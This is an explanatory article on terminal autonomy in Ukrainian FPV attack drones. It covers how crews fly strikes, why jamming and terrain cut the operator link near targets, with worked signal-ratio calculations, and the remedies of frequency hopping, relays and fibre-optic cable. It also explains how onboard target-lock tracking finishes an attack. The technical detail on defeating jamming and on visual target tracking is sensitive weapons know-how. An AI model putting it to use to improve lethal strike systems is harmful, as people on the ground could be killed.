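# Terminal autonomy in Ukrainian attack drones when jamming cuts the operator link

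## How an attack drone is flown and what operator takeover means

Terminal autonomy is an attack drone's ability to complete the last part of its flight, from committing to a target until impact, without operator commands. In the Russia-Ukraine war it matters most for first-person-view (FPV) drones, small four-propeller aircraft that an operator steers by watching live video from a front-mounted camera. An attack FPV carries an explosive charge and blows up with its target. These drones reached the battlefield in early 2023, and both armies soon used them in huge numbers. Ukraine's defence minister put state deliveries for 2024 at more than 1.5 million, according to The Kyiv Independent's *‘He’s mine’*. One front-line unit flies drones that cost $300 to $500 each, according to the same article.

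An operator who flies by video depends on a radio link, which the enemy can jam by overwhelming it with radio noise. Manufacturers have responded with software that follows an object the operator has marked in the video and steers the drone into it, even if the link is lost. Another response is to replace the radio link with a fibre-optic cable, which carries no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported that fibre-optic drones had grown from about a fifth to 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses. Their operators keep control to the end as long as the cable holds, so the problems of terminal autonomy mainly concern drones that still fly by radio.

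### One strike, flown by hand

The pilot wears goggles that show the drone's video and works a hand controller. A navigator watches the same picture on a screen, usually with a second feed from a reconnaissance drone overhead, and tells the pilot how to reach the target. An explosives engineer fits and arms the charge. Some crews add a fourth person to fly a relay drone, which passes on the signal from a point between the crew and the target. RSI Europe, a company that trains such crews, treats the navigator as the team leader, and its analyst Liudvikas Jaškūnas says that the pilot may never see the target directly and has to trust the navigator's directions. The singular term "the operator" is therefore a simplification, because the pilot controls the drone while other crew members supply much of the judgement.

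Two radio channels connect the crew to the drone. One carries commands from the controller to a receiver on board, and the other carries pictures from a video transmitter to the goggles. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months on a Ukrainian FPV team. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he reports that a quarter of the drones had a fault that kept them on the ground, most often in the receiver or the video transmitter. He writes that the drones had no compass, satellite receiver or inertial navigation, and that the pilot found the way by knowing the terrain and listening to the navigator.

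A reporter from The Kyiv Independent spent 8 December 2024 in a dugout near Kupiansk, in north-eastern Ukraine, with a crew from the Achilles Strike Drone Battalion. Early that morning a reconnaissance team found about six Russian infantrymen creeping along a tree line. One of the crew prepared a seven-inch drone with a fragmentation charge tied underneath, and the pilot, a former programmer with the call sign Skuba, launched it. The flight lasted about four minutes. At the tree line the navigator, Skhid, picked out a soldier in the drone's video. Skuba had to find a gap in the branches quickly, because a single twig can bring down a quadcopter and a soldier has time to shoot one that lingers. When an opening came, the drone dived. The last second of video showed the man dropping to the ground with his back to the drone, and the picture cut out on impact.

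The crew then checked the reconnaissance feed, which runs a few seconds late, and saw no explosion because the charge was a dud. A second drone left for the same spot within two minutes, and its charge exploded.

Most crews do worse than this. By Jajcay's count, 43% of the team's sorties ended with the drone hitting the right target and exploding, while enemy jamming alone brought down 31%. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites operators who reported success rates of 10 to 15% for most small FPV missions and 30 to 50% for highly skilled operators.

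A pilot who is steering a drone to impact can still break off the approach, as long as the video and the commands get through. Later the same day, Skuba made several failed passes at a soldier who kept dodging, before the drone exploded a metre and a half from the man's feet. FPV drones cannot really hover or fly slowly, so breaking off means flying past the target and coming round again.

Pilots sometimes call off an attack to spare someone. On 17 June 2025, a drone crew commander from Ukraine's 414th Brigade was flying a drone toward a Russian infantryman when the man raised his hands. The pilot held off and used the drone to escort him to Ukrainian positions, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian troops capture Russian soldier using FPV drone* (2025), which relied on the brigade's account. The Week's *Russian drone aborts strike after seeing civilians* (2025) describes a viral clip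 of a Russian FPV drone turning away from a car at the last second. Russian accounts spread the clip, and it flatters the Russian army, so it is weak evidence of how Russian pilots usually behave, though somewhat better evidence that a pilot can turn away that late.

An operator who flies the dive by hand can notice a mistake and turn away, but how much that helps depends on the video and on the person watching it. A United Nations inquiry, whose findings are on ReliefWeb, examined footage of Russian drone attacks on civilians and concluded that the operators could clearly see their victims and meant to hit them. In other cases the video does not show enough. Skhid told The Kyiv Independent that crews quite often cannot tell a dead body from a man pretending to be dead.

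### Three things people call autonomy

Software that flies part of the mission is usually called "autonomy", but the term doesn't make clear what the software controls and what the operator controls. CSIS found that Ukraine has no legal or policy definition of autonomy, and that its military uses "autonomous" and "unmanned" more or less interchangeably. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* notes that "autonomy" and "AI" are similarly blurred, and quotes the analyst Kate Bondar, who suspects that marketing drives much of the talk.

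In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of the Ukrainian guidance company The Fourth Law, distinguishes three things software can do without a human: navigate, fly towards a target, and choose a target. A drone may do any one of these without the others.

When jamming blocks GPS, a drone can still work out its position, typically by comparing camera images with stored maps. Ukraine's long-range strike drones navigate this way along routes that usually have more than 1,000 waypoints. One of them, the Lyutyi, can fly parts of a route of over 1,000 kilometres by itself, but CSIS reports that operators fly the final approach mainly by hand. An FPV with target lock works the other way round, with the operator flying it towards the target and the drone flying the last stretch itself.

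The "autonomy" in "terminal autonomy" refers to target lock, which lets a drone follow a chosen target. Ukrainians usually call this "last-mile" navigation or targeting. NPR watched a test in a field outside Kyiv in which a pilot with the call sign Professor steered a drone towards a moving car, selected it, and waited for a red flash on the monitor to confirm the lock. Professor then let go of the stick, and the onboard computer flew the drone to the car. On this model, the computer handles the last 500 metres.

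Choosing a target means deciding which object to attack. In that test, Professor chose the target, and the head of the company's test team described human target selection as the safeguard. If software also makes this choice, the drone is an autonomous weapon under US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which applies the term to any system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

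*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) uses "last mile" for two different designs. One is a weapon that makes the final selection among possible targets, within limits that people set beforehand, as some anti-ship missiles do. The other is a weapon under human control whose software can complete the attack if the link goes down. An FPV with target lock is closer to the second, though calling the software a "fallback" is slightly misleading. The pilot needs working video to mark the target, and so has to engage the lock and give up control before the link fails.

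### Taking control back, and merely stopping

The drone therefore takes over from the pilot at a definite moment. Manufacturers told CSIS that the VGI-9 is one of the most widely used targeting systems. With it, the pilot confirms the target on the screen and switches on the lock, and the drone then descends without further input. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the aim slightly with the right-hand stick, for instance towards a tank's thinner armour.

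Operator takeover means that the operator resumes control of the drone, either on their own initiative or because the automation has returned it. This includes resuming control to call off the attack. A slight adjustment would not count as takeover. A handback is when the automation returns control. The software can do this alone, but a takeover also requires an operator who can act. If the software hands back control when the operator has no link, the drone is left uncontrolled.

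Handing control back to the pilot can work well in other parts of the flight. The VGI-9 has a cruise mode that holds altitude, speed and direction, so a pilot who runs into jamming can let the drone fly through the jammed zone and then look for a target beyond it. The Fourth Law has been developing a drone whose software would fly a bombing run, drop the bomb and return control to the pilot for the trip home. In both cases, some of the flight remains after the handback and the pilot has a link to the drone. When an FPV is a second or two from a tank, very little of the flight remains and the pilot often has no link.

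An abort ends an attack before impact by having the drone turn away, crash somewhere harmless or disarm its warhead. It requires less than full control does. To fly the drone again, a pilot must be able to receive video and send commands, and must have enough time to make sense of the picture. Stopping the attack might take a single command, and the reason for sending it could come from another source, such as the reconnaissance feed. It might take no command if the makers have programmed the drone to break off under certain conditions. A drone that the operator can no longer take over could therefore still abort, if it were built to.

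Lost-link behaviour is what the makers have programmed a drone to do when the operator link fails. It may carry on with the attack, hold its course, climb, turn back or crash. Target lock makes carrying on with the attack a practical choice. A basic FPV has no comparable programmed response. Jajcay describes how pilots who expected to lose the signal near the ground would sometimes climb, point the drone at the target and hope that inertia would carry it there. Once the signal was lost on those sorties, nothing steered the drone and nobody could abort the attack. The human was therefore already out of the last seconds without target lock, although people describe target lock as what removed them.

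### Requirements that count on the operator

A military requirement is a buyer's written, testable statement of what a system must do, and testers check the product against it. For example, a ministry might require that a drone hit a truck moving at 50 km/h in eight trials out of ten. Testers can check this by running the trials and counting the hits.

Now suppose the ministry adds that, when the tracking software's confidence drops below a set value, the system shall alert the operator, who will decide whether to continue. This looks like a safeguard, and it is testable too. On a range with a clean signal the warning appears in the goggles, the pilot takes the stick, and the drone passes. But the safeguard works only if all of the following hold at the moment of doubt:

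1. The warning reaches the operator.
2. The operator has video good enough to judge by.
3. Enough time remains to decide and act.
4. The operator's command reaches the drone.

None of these is in the text, which does not require that takeover be possible in the terminal phase. The drafters named the operator as the remedy and assumed the rest. A rule that an operator "shall be able to override" the software has the same gap if it doesn't specify when and over what link. So does a test plan in which every trial takes place without jamming.

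Careful analysts can do this too. CSIS writes that current Ukrainian practice lets operators override autonomous functions and so keeps the critical judgements under human control. In the same paper, it attributes the appeal of last-mile guidance to the drone's ability to lock on from outside jamming range and proceed "without a human in the loop". These statements can both be true only if "override" means override before the lock or while the link lasts, which is a much weaker assurance than the first statement suggests on its own.

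Buyers want target lock because the link tends to fail close to the target, so the operator is most likely to be cut off in the attacks for which they bought the software. In those attacks, a requirement for operator takeover can't stop a drone that is already diving at the wrong truck. The requirement might still lead to a more careful choice of target before the lock, or ensure that a named person answers for the result. Those benefits may be worth having, but a ministry that wants them could ask for them directly.

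## Why the operator link fails near the target

An FPV drone tends to lose its link near the target because a jammer beside the target drowns out the operator's signal, or because the drone descends behind something that blocks the signal. Both problems get worse as the drone closes in, and they often occur together.

### A near jammer against a distant operator

A radio receiver can pick out a signal only if it is strong enough compared with everything else on the same frequency. In РБК-Україна's *Штучний інтелект та "автопілот"* (2026), Maksym Teftul, who manages jamming products at the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Industries, describes jamming as a contest of power. He says jammers put out 50 watts or more, far more than the transmitters that connect pilot and drone.

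Russia entered the war with powerful jammers on heavy trucks, which its army had designed for a conventional war. Drones created a need for small jammers that protect a single vehicle, position or soldier, and according to the same article, jammers became common at the end of 2023. Unmanned Airspace quotes a report by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, that lists short-range jammers as part of the "now ubiquitous" protection on Russian vehicles and fighting positions. A drone that attacks a truck may therefore be flying towards a jammer.

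In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a receiver twice as far away gets a quarter of the power. *Objective 3.10*, an engineering course text, works out the received power from the wanted transmitter and from the jammer, then divides one by the other. The frequency and the receiving antenna are the same for both, so those terms cancel. The text puts the signal on top. With the jamming on top instead, the result is:

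jamming ÷ signal = (jammer power ÷ operator power) × (operator distance ÷ jammer distance)²

Both distances are measured to the drone, and "power" includes any increase from an antenna that concentrates the transmission in one direction. Suppose the two transmitters are equally powerful, the operator is 10 km from the drone and the jammer is 500 metres from it. The operator is 20 times as far away, and 20 squared is 400, so the jamming arrives 400 times as strong as the commands. That is a difference of 26 decibels (dB), a scale on which each tenfold increase in power adds 10.

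With the operator's distance fixed at 10 km and equal power on both sides, the formula gives these values:

| Jammer's distance from the drone | Jamming relative to the operator's signal | Decibels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | equal | 0 |
| 5 km | 4 times | 6 |
| 2 km | 25 times | 14 |
| 1 km | 100 times | 20 |
| 500 m | 400 times | 26 |
| 100 m | 10,000 times | 40 |

As the drone approaches the jammer from 500 metres to 100 metres away, the jamming it receives becomes 25 times stronger, while the operator's signal hardly changes. Even at 500 metres, the signal from a jammer with a hundredth of the operator's power would be four times as strong as the operator's.

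More transmitter power is a poor solution, since the crew would need 400 times as much just to match the jammer at 500 metres. Moving closer works in principle. JED's *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, an article in an electronic-warfare journal, calls this "burn through" and gives an example in which a receiver 4 km from a jammer can pick up a friendly transmitter up to about 2.5 km away. With the jammer at 3 km, that limit falls to 1.9 km. An FPV crew can't follow its drone to the target, so the jammer always has the advantage of distance there.

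A receiver can keep working even when the jamming is stronger than the signal. *Objective 3.10* gives an example in which an aircraft tries to jam a missile site's radio, which can still work when the noise is about 17 times as strong as the signal. The jamming fails from 75 km and succeeds from 50 km. If an FPV's receiver had the same tolerance, and the operator's and jammer's transmitters were equal, commands from 10 km away would stop getting through about 2.5 km from the jammer.

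Taken literally, though, the formula overstates the effect of jamming. If the jammer transmits at 50 watts and the operator at one, the formula makes the jamming 50 times as strong as the operator's signal when both are 10 km from the drone. That would make it impossible to fly an FPV anywhere near the front, yet crews do so every day. A real jammer usually spreads its power over many frequencies, so only part of it enters the drone's channel, and hills and trees block jammers too. The formula is more useful for showing how fast the jamming strengthens relative to the operator's signal than for predicting exactly where the link will fail.

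### Dropping out of sight

Even without jamming, a diving drone can lose its link because its radio needs a mostly clear path to the crew. Jajcay writes that drones began to lose the connection near the ground because of obstacles, with the operator often as much as 10 km away. Some targets were out of reach because they were behind a hill or a tall building.

Suppose a crew's antenna is on a five-metre mast 10 km from the target, and a line of 15-metre trees stands 100 metres in front of the target. Over that distance the path from mast to drone is almost level, so the trees block it once the drone drops below about 15 metres. The drone would then have 30 metres left to fly in a 30-degree dive, or about 85 metres on a shallow 10-degree approach. A hill could cut the link much earlier. Radio waves bend a little around edges and pass through thin foliage, so the picture often breaks up before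 it disappears.

Even over flat, open ground, the operator's signal weakens as the drone descends, because the signal reflected off the ground partly cancels the direct one. In the formula that JED uses for low antennas at frequencies up to 1,000 MHz, received power falls with the fourth power of distance, and also falls as either antenna gets lower. By that formula, a drone that descends from 50 metres to 5 metres loses 20 dB, or 99% of the power it received from the crew. For a jammer a few hundred metres away, the better guide is the square law, which doesn't include antenna height. When the drone is low, the operator's signal may therefore be weaker than the jammer's by more than the 26 dB in the earlier example.

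TWZ's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way*, an early report on target lock in Ukraine, noted that FPV video often turns patchy or cuts out just before impact. It gave local jamming and low flight as causes, and it is hard to tell from the video alone which is responsible. Even if the jammers were destroyed, many of the links would still fail because the drones fly low.

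A satellite link avoids the tree line but can also drop out. The Hornet, a strike drone made by Perennial Autonomy, communicates with its operator through a Starlink terminal. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment and a former drone operator, says in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) that the signal can vanish during sharp manoeuvres or a steep dive. This probably happens because the antenna tilts away from the satellite.

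### Seeing without steering, and steering without seeing

Jammers act on receivers, and the command and video channels have separate ones. The command receiver is on the drone, so it gets closer to the target's jammer as the drone approaches. The video receiver stays at the ground station with the crew. GlobalSpec's *EW 102*, a textbook extract, explains that to block a drone's downlink, which carries the video, a jammer must get enough power to the ground station.

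A small jammer on a truck should therefore cut off the commands first. The crew's video receiver may be 10 km from the jammer, about as far as it is from the drone's own transmitter, and the jammer gains no advantage at that receiver as the drone approaches. The pilot can then watch the drone fly towards the wrong vehicle without being able to turn it. Other jammers target the video, as Teftul points out, and their signals have to reach the pilot's side of the front.

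Obstacles weaken both the video and command links, but video probably degrades sooner because its wider channel lets in more background noise. In one recording of a drone's signals, the analysis software in *LEMMO* (2026) identified a video link about 10 MHz wide and a command link that used only about 1.3 MHz at a time. When the video fails first, the pilot can still steer but can't see where the drone is going. *SoK* (2019), a survey of drone security, describes an experiment in which jamming only the video left the operator unable to manoeuvre a drone that was out of sight.

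Losing either the video or the command link is enough to ruin a pilot's attack. A crew that loses only the video could still abort using the reconnaissance feed, but a crew that loses the command link cannot abort, even with a perfect picture. A jammer on the target disrupts the command link more than the video.

Footage that Russian forces reportedly intercepted from a Ukrainian FPV appears to show the channels failing separately. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*, which relies on an analysis by the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, reports that the warning "RXLOSS", for loss of the received signal, comes up several times early in the clip. At 56 seconds a menu appears, and the drone waits for the operator to confirm a target. At 1:02 the drone locks on, the message changes from "Aim" to "Attacking", and the drone flies at the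 chosen point without further input.

The warnings appeared on a picture that was still being transmitted, so the drone was losing commands while its video transmitter worked. The link must also have recovered enough for the operator to confirm the target. But the clip shows the video a Russian receiver picked up, and the crew's own picture may have been worse or missing at times. It is also unclear from the warnings whether a jammer or an obstacle caused them. Still, the clip shows that the link was already unreliable before the lock, while the pilot still had to fly the drone.

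### Changing frequency

The simplest way to keep the operator connected is to use a frequency the enemy isn't jamming. An analyst with the call sign Alex, from Typhoon, a drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard, explained to Gosselin-Malo (*Of fiber-optics and FPVs*, 2025) how the unit does this. Alex tracks which frequencies Russian jammers cover, looks for gaps and tells the pilots which control and video frequencies still work. When a pilot loses a drone, the unit checks its frequency, height and route for a pattern. By November 2025, however, many Russian systems could cover almost all frequencies.

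Crews also disrupt each other's flights. Jajcay writes that as many as a dozen teams might share a handful of frequencies because their cheap analogue radios offered little choice, and that a team sometimes waited half an hour for a free one. Interference from other drones ruined at least 3% of the sorties flown by Jajcay's team, and Ukrainian jammers that came on without warning ruined about another 3%.

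Better radios use frequency hopping, changing frequency many times a second in a sequence that the transmitter and receiver share. How well this works depends on the jammer, as the models in *Ultra-CAN* (2026), a study of drone telemetry, illustrate. A jammer that covers a quarter of the channels hits a quarter of the transmissions, and one that sweeps blindly across eight channels hits about an eighth. But a jammer that covers the whole band hits every transmission, however fast the radio hops.

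Jamming a whole band takes "an immense power output", according to *UAV Traffic Management* (2022), a survey of communication security, but it takes much less when the drone is close to the target. The command link in the *LEMMO* recording hopped across about 55 MHz and used about 1.3 MHz at a time, so only about a fortieth of the power from a jammer covering the full range would fall on the channel in use. Even so, in the example above, the jamming would be roughly ten times as strong as the commands at 500 metres and more than 200 times as strong at 100 metres. Hopping spreads the jammer's power and lets the drone get closer before the link fails, but the link still fails near the target because the jammer is much closer to the drone than the operator is.

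The survey describes a jammer that Pärlin, Alam and Le Moullec built with a simple software-defined radio. It exploited the known patterns of two common remote-control systems and disrupted them with less power than a sweeping jammer needed. Jajcay, who served in 2024 and 2025, found frequency hopping still rare on FPVs. Hopping adds little weight and doesn't reduce the drone's range, so the main obstacles are the price of better radios and how quickly the other side adapts.

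### Relaying the signal

A relay drone's height gives it a better line of sight over obstacles, and its position between the crew and the attack drone shortens the final radio link.

In the earlier example, a relay 200 metres up and 2 km from the target would let the attack drone descend to about 5 metres behind the same trees, instead of 15, before losing sight of the relay. If the relay's transmitter is as powerful as the crew's, it also reduces the jammer's advantage at 500 metres from 400 times to 16, which a tolerant receiver might be able to handle. At 100 metres the advantage is 400 times again, so the relay gives the pilot several hundred more metres of control but doesn't guarantee control over the last hundred.

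To use a relay, the crew needs a second aircraft, often a fourth member to fly it, and enough battery to keep it up for the whole attack. A relay high enough to have line of sight to the attack drone is also exposed to the enemy, and its receivers can pick up jamming that hills would block for a crew on the ground. The aircraft itself can be cheap. RUSI (2025) lists radio relay among the jobs that Ukraine's modular drones do at low cost.

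Both armies have extended the idea. Defense News described drone "motherships", which carry FPVs towards the target, as increasingly common in Ukraine in late 2025. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), in Washington, reported that Russian developers had modified some Molniya drones to do the same. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, describes Russian drones that form a chain, each relaying the signal to the next. Ukrainian analysts think this could let an operator manually steer a Shahed long-range attack drone on its final approach.

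A satellite acts as a relay that no crew has to fly. In Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones*, Oleksiy Babenko, the head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, put the price of a Starlink terminal at about 18,000 hryvnias, or some $420 at his exchange rate. A basic FPV costs about the same, so the terminal makes more sense on a larger drone. Distance from the operator hardly matters with Starlink, but the signal can still drop out in the dive, as it does on the Hornet.

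### Running a cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a spool of glass fibre as it flies, and the fibre carries commands and video. Russia began using such drones in 2023, according to 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable*. Neither jamming nor a tree line interrupts the signal, so the pilot usually has a clear picture until impact. Fibre is the only one of the three remedies that deals with both causes of link loss in the last hundred metres.

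The weight of the spool limits a fibre-optic drone's range. The F5, a small drone for assault troops, flies 6 km on fibre (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian drone maker is pitching its new five-inch strike FPV*). Two much larger models have a stated range of up to 25 km (24 Канал, 2026, *Нові FPV-дрони "Української бронетехніки"*). Some FPVs have used lines as long as 50 km, and a Chinese company now sells reels of 70 to 100 km in Russia (Safronov, 2026, *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*). A bigger spool can make the drone slower and less manoeuvrable and leave less capacity for explosives (Safronov, 2026).

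The cable also restricts how the pilot flies. It can snag, and Jajcay says a drone trailing one can't really double back or circle a target without risking a tangle. Several operators Jajcay spoke to resisted using fibre for these reasons. A pilot who sees a civilian at the last moment can still use the link to turn away, but may find it hard to come round for another attempt.

Fibre drones are also expensive. In 2025, Jajcay put one with 10 km of cable at about twice the cost of a comparable radio model. Cable has since become far more expensive because data centres and both armies are competing for it. StateWatch's *DOT April Procurement Report* (2026), a Ukrainian review of military purchasing, found that a kilometre of standard cable in China rose from $2.33 in January 2025 to $30 by the end of March 2026. The price of a fibre FPV on Ukraine's state marketplace rose from 30,000–60,000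 hryvnias to 66,000–122,000 (very roughly $1,500–2,800). Babenko estimated that the fibre alone for a 35 km coil cost about $700.

New factories won't increase the supply of optical fibre quickly, because a plant for the glass rods that manufacturers draw into fibre typically takes 18 to 24 months to build. China makes about 60% of the world's fibre, and its main manufacturers have orders stretching into early 2027, according to the American Ceramic Society.

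The armies have kept buying fibre-optic drones despite these drawbacks. Ukraine's defence ministry said that suppliers delivered 374,000 of them in 2025 under its procurement agency's contracts, and that by April 2026 troops had already received more than 92% as many again. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) reports that the ministry now adjusts contract prices as the cost of fibre changes, so that manufacturers can keep delivering. In November 2026, Russia increased its use of fibre-guided Molniya drones in several parts of the front, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

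### Why fibre left a demand for onboard guidance

Fibre-optic drones keep the pilot in control until impact, and armies are buying them by the hundred thousand. They have taken over much of the work at short range, as the National Guard's 70% share shows. The remaining demand for software to finish the attack comes mostly from attacks for which a cable is too heavy, too expensive or too awkward.

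Range seems to be the most important of these. Ukraine has been attacking supply routes, depots and command posts well behind the front with what it calls "middle strike" drones. The defence ministry says that onboard AI takes control of these drones as they approach the target, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). A longer cable would reduce the payload a drone can carry, while a target-lock module weighs the same at any range. In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, George Barros of ISW says that autonomy in the final metres helps the Hornet because some Russian vehicles carry jammers. The Hornet uses Starlink to reach the convoy, and its software guides it where the satellite link might fail.

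Expensive cable is a weaker reason to choose radio drones with target lock than it seems, because buyers kept buying fibre-optic drones in large numbers while the price of cable rose, and the cable shortage may ease. The cable will still be heavy and prone to snagging, and the drones will still need skilled pilots. In 2025, ISW cited a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv as saying that Russian forces there still relied largely on radio-controlled FPVs because they lacked trained drone operators.

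Some buyers would want the autonomy software even if every link were perfect. Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics told Business Insider, in an interview that 24 Канал relayed, that autonomous functions also let one operator control more drones at once, which matters to a country whose enemy has more soldiers. A fibre-optic cable doesn't help with this, because the drone still occupies a pilot until it hits.

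## How onboard target lock finishes the attack

A drone with target lock uses its camera and a small onboard computer to steer itself through the last stretch of the flight without a link to its operator. Once the lock is on, a jammer beside the target can therefore do little to disrupt the attack.

### From the pilot's mark to impact

Before each mission, the crew enters a PIN into the VGI-9 targeting system, so an enemy who captures the drone without the code can't use its targeting. In flight, the pilot watches the usual video with an enlarged view in one corner. The screen also shows how strong the received signal is and how far it is above the noise. CSIS reports that the second figure drops to about zero or below when the enemy is jamming.

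These readings help the pilot decide when to lock onto the target. Waiting for a closer look can make the pilot surer of the target, but the link may drop before the pilot marks it. Locking early means judging from a smaller, blurrier image.

In The Fourth Law's demonstration to CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck in the enlarged view and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and the onboard computer took over flying. One program tracked the truck and another managed the flight, while a neural network (software trained on examples rather than given hand-written rules) kept correcting the truck's outline. The drone's video was analogue and low-resolution, which is still common because such cameras are cheap and reliable.

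Computer-vision researchers call this task visual tracking, and it is older than the war. Skydio, an American drone maker, developed its first tracking software for consumer drones in 2014, to film athletes, and later adapted it for military reconnaissance. The basic method is a loop:

1. The software stores a description of whatever is inside the box. In the simplest case this is the patch of picture itself, a small grid of brightness values.
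2. When the next frame arrives, the software searches around the object's last position for the area that best matches the description.
3. It moves the box there and measures how far the object is from where it should appear if the drone is on course.
4. It turns that difference into a steering correction and starts again with the next frame.

The software has more detail to work with as the drone gets closer to its target. In a camera picture that is 720 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees, a six-metre truck seen from the side is about 4 pixels long at 500 metres, 22 at 100 metres and 108 at 20 metres. Enlarging the picture on the pilot's screen makes the truck easier to see but adds no detail. A higher-resolution camera or a narrower lens does, which is probably one reason guidance modules often come with their own camera.

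The stored description also goes out of date quickly. As the drone closes from 500 metres to 50, the truck becomes ten times as long in the picture and covers a hundred times the area. The software has to keep rescaling or replacing the description, and each replacement may include some of the background by mistake.

A single camera gives the target's direction but doesn't directly measure its distance. If the drone keeps its nose pointed at a truck crossing its path, it flies a curve and tends to end up behind the truck. Software that steers to keep the truck's direction steady instead flies towards where the truck is going to be. Sailors use the same principle to predict collisions, because a ship that stays in the same direction while it grows larger is on course to meet theirs.

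Human pilots also find crossing targets hard, and link delay makes them harder. CSIS lists delays of two to three seconds among the pilots' problems. In that time, a truck at 50 km/h travels about 28 to 42 metres. Direct analogue video normally has a much shorter delay, so the CSIS figure may describe digital links or chains of relays. The onboard loop avoids the radio delay.

When the link fails, the onboard guidance loop keeps running unchanged, but the crew can no longer influence the attack. On a drone with The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module, the operator can move the aim point or correct the attack until the link fails, according to 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026). After that, the drone continues toward its last target.

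### Following pixels and recognising objects

Locking onto a patch of pixels is fairly simple technology. The Kyiv Independent likens it to the focus tracking that decent cameras have had for years. Its earlier article, *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own* (July 2025), also compares it to autofocus and contrasts it with the neural networks in the TFL-1.

Because a patch lock is simple, it works on almost anything the pilot can see. The pilot can mark a bunker entrance, a stack of crates or a gun under branches, and the software will follow that piece of the picture without any training on bunkers or guns. But its only information about the target is how it looked a moment ago.

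Suppose a target truck drives from sunlight into shade, and the brightness values of four neighbouring points along its side halve from 200, 100, 200 and 100 to 100, 50, 100 and 50. Software that compares the raw values will find a poor match. Many trackers avoid this by first correcting for overall brightness and contrast, which makes the two patterns identical.

The truck is harder to match when only its front half is in shadow. The values are then 100, 50, 200 and 100, and no single brightness correction will restore the original pattern. The score falls to about 0.69 on a common scale where 1 is a perfect match. Something else nearby, such as a bush, may now match better than the truck.

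A tree is worse because it briefly hides the truck completely. At 50 km/h, the truck takes about 0.7 seconds to pass behind ten metres of foliage, and a camera that takes 30 frames a second will record about 20 frames without it. In each of those frames, a crude tracker picks the best match it can find, which is now part of the tree, and adds leaves to its stored description of the truck, so the drone is flying at the tree by the time the truck reappears.

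A more robust tracker treats a sudden drop in the match score as a sign that something is blocking its view of the truck. It stops updating its description of the truck, moves the box forward at the truck's last known speed, and searches for a match to that description where the truck should reappear. This works if the truck kept going and still looks much the same.

Object recognition gives the software a second source of information. Engineers train a network on many labelled pictures of vehicles and people, shown in sun and shade, from different angles and partly hidden. In flight, the network draws a box around each object it detects in a frame and labels it with a type and a confidence score. It can still detect a half-shaded truck if the training pictures included enough examples.

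A network cannot detect a truck that is completely out of sight, but it can find the truck again when it emerges, even if it has turned or is in different light. Azhnyuk told The Kyiv Independent that recognising targets as they pass through shadows and tree lines was among the biggest changes in the company's software.

After recognising a truck, the software still has to determine whether it is the one the pilot marked. It usually looks for the detected object that is closest to the predicted position and most similar to the earlier image. This is easy on an empty road, but in a convoy the software can pick the wrong vehicle, even if its network is very good at recognising trucks.

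Recognition can also shift the lock from the point the pilot marked. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters that the guidance system had a trained "memory bank" of things such as motorcycles and cars, and would adjust to a car if the mark wasn't on it. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) presents this as a convenience, which it must be when the target is a few pixels wide. It also means that the software partly determines which object the drone locks onto.

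Current systems seem to combine the two methods. In The Fourth Law's demonstration, one program followed the truck while a network refined its outline. *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, Velhan's November 2025 summary of reporting by Le Monde, lists three modes for the TFL-1: manual tracking, AI targeting and an enhanced neural-network mode for armoured targets. The separate mode for armour suggests that large, distinctive objects are easier to recognise. An engineer from Ukraine's 412th Nemesis Brigade, call sign Tony, said reliable performance was extremely difficult to achieve, especially in recognising soldiers on foot without advanced optics.

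Part of the difficulty is the training material. Kate Bondar, the CSIS analyst, told The Kyiv Independent that Ukraine has collected an enormous amount of drone footage, but most of it comes from cheap analogue cameras. She said networks trained on it can tell a tank from a person, but can't reliably tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one or a soldier from a civilian. The drone's computer is also small, so Ukrainian developers train small networks on small sets of pictures, often starting from free software, and retrain them as Russian forces change their camouflage.

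### From the first clips to routine purchases

Russia seems to have used the technology first. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) places Russia's first use of machine vision in mid to late 2023, on the Lancet-3 attack drone. On 6 January 2024, the Ukrainian analyst Serhii Flesh reported intercepting video from a Russian FPV drone that could lock on to targets automatically.

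Ukrainian footage followed in March. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine begins using FPV drones with post-target-lock autonomous homing* describes a clip from soldiers of the 60th and 63rd Mechanised Brigades in which a drone locks onto its target, loses its link to Russian jamming and still hits the target. Serhii Sternenko, the volunteer fundraiser who shared the clip, said the technology needed more work. He asked donors for 50 million hryvnias to pay for more than 1,300 such drones, or about $900 each, some of them fixed-wing or equipped for night flying.

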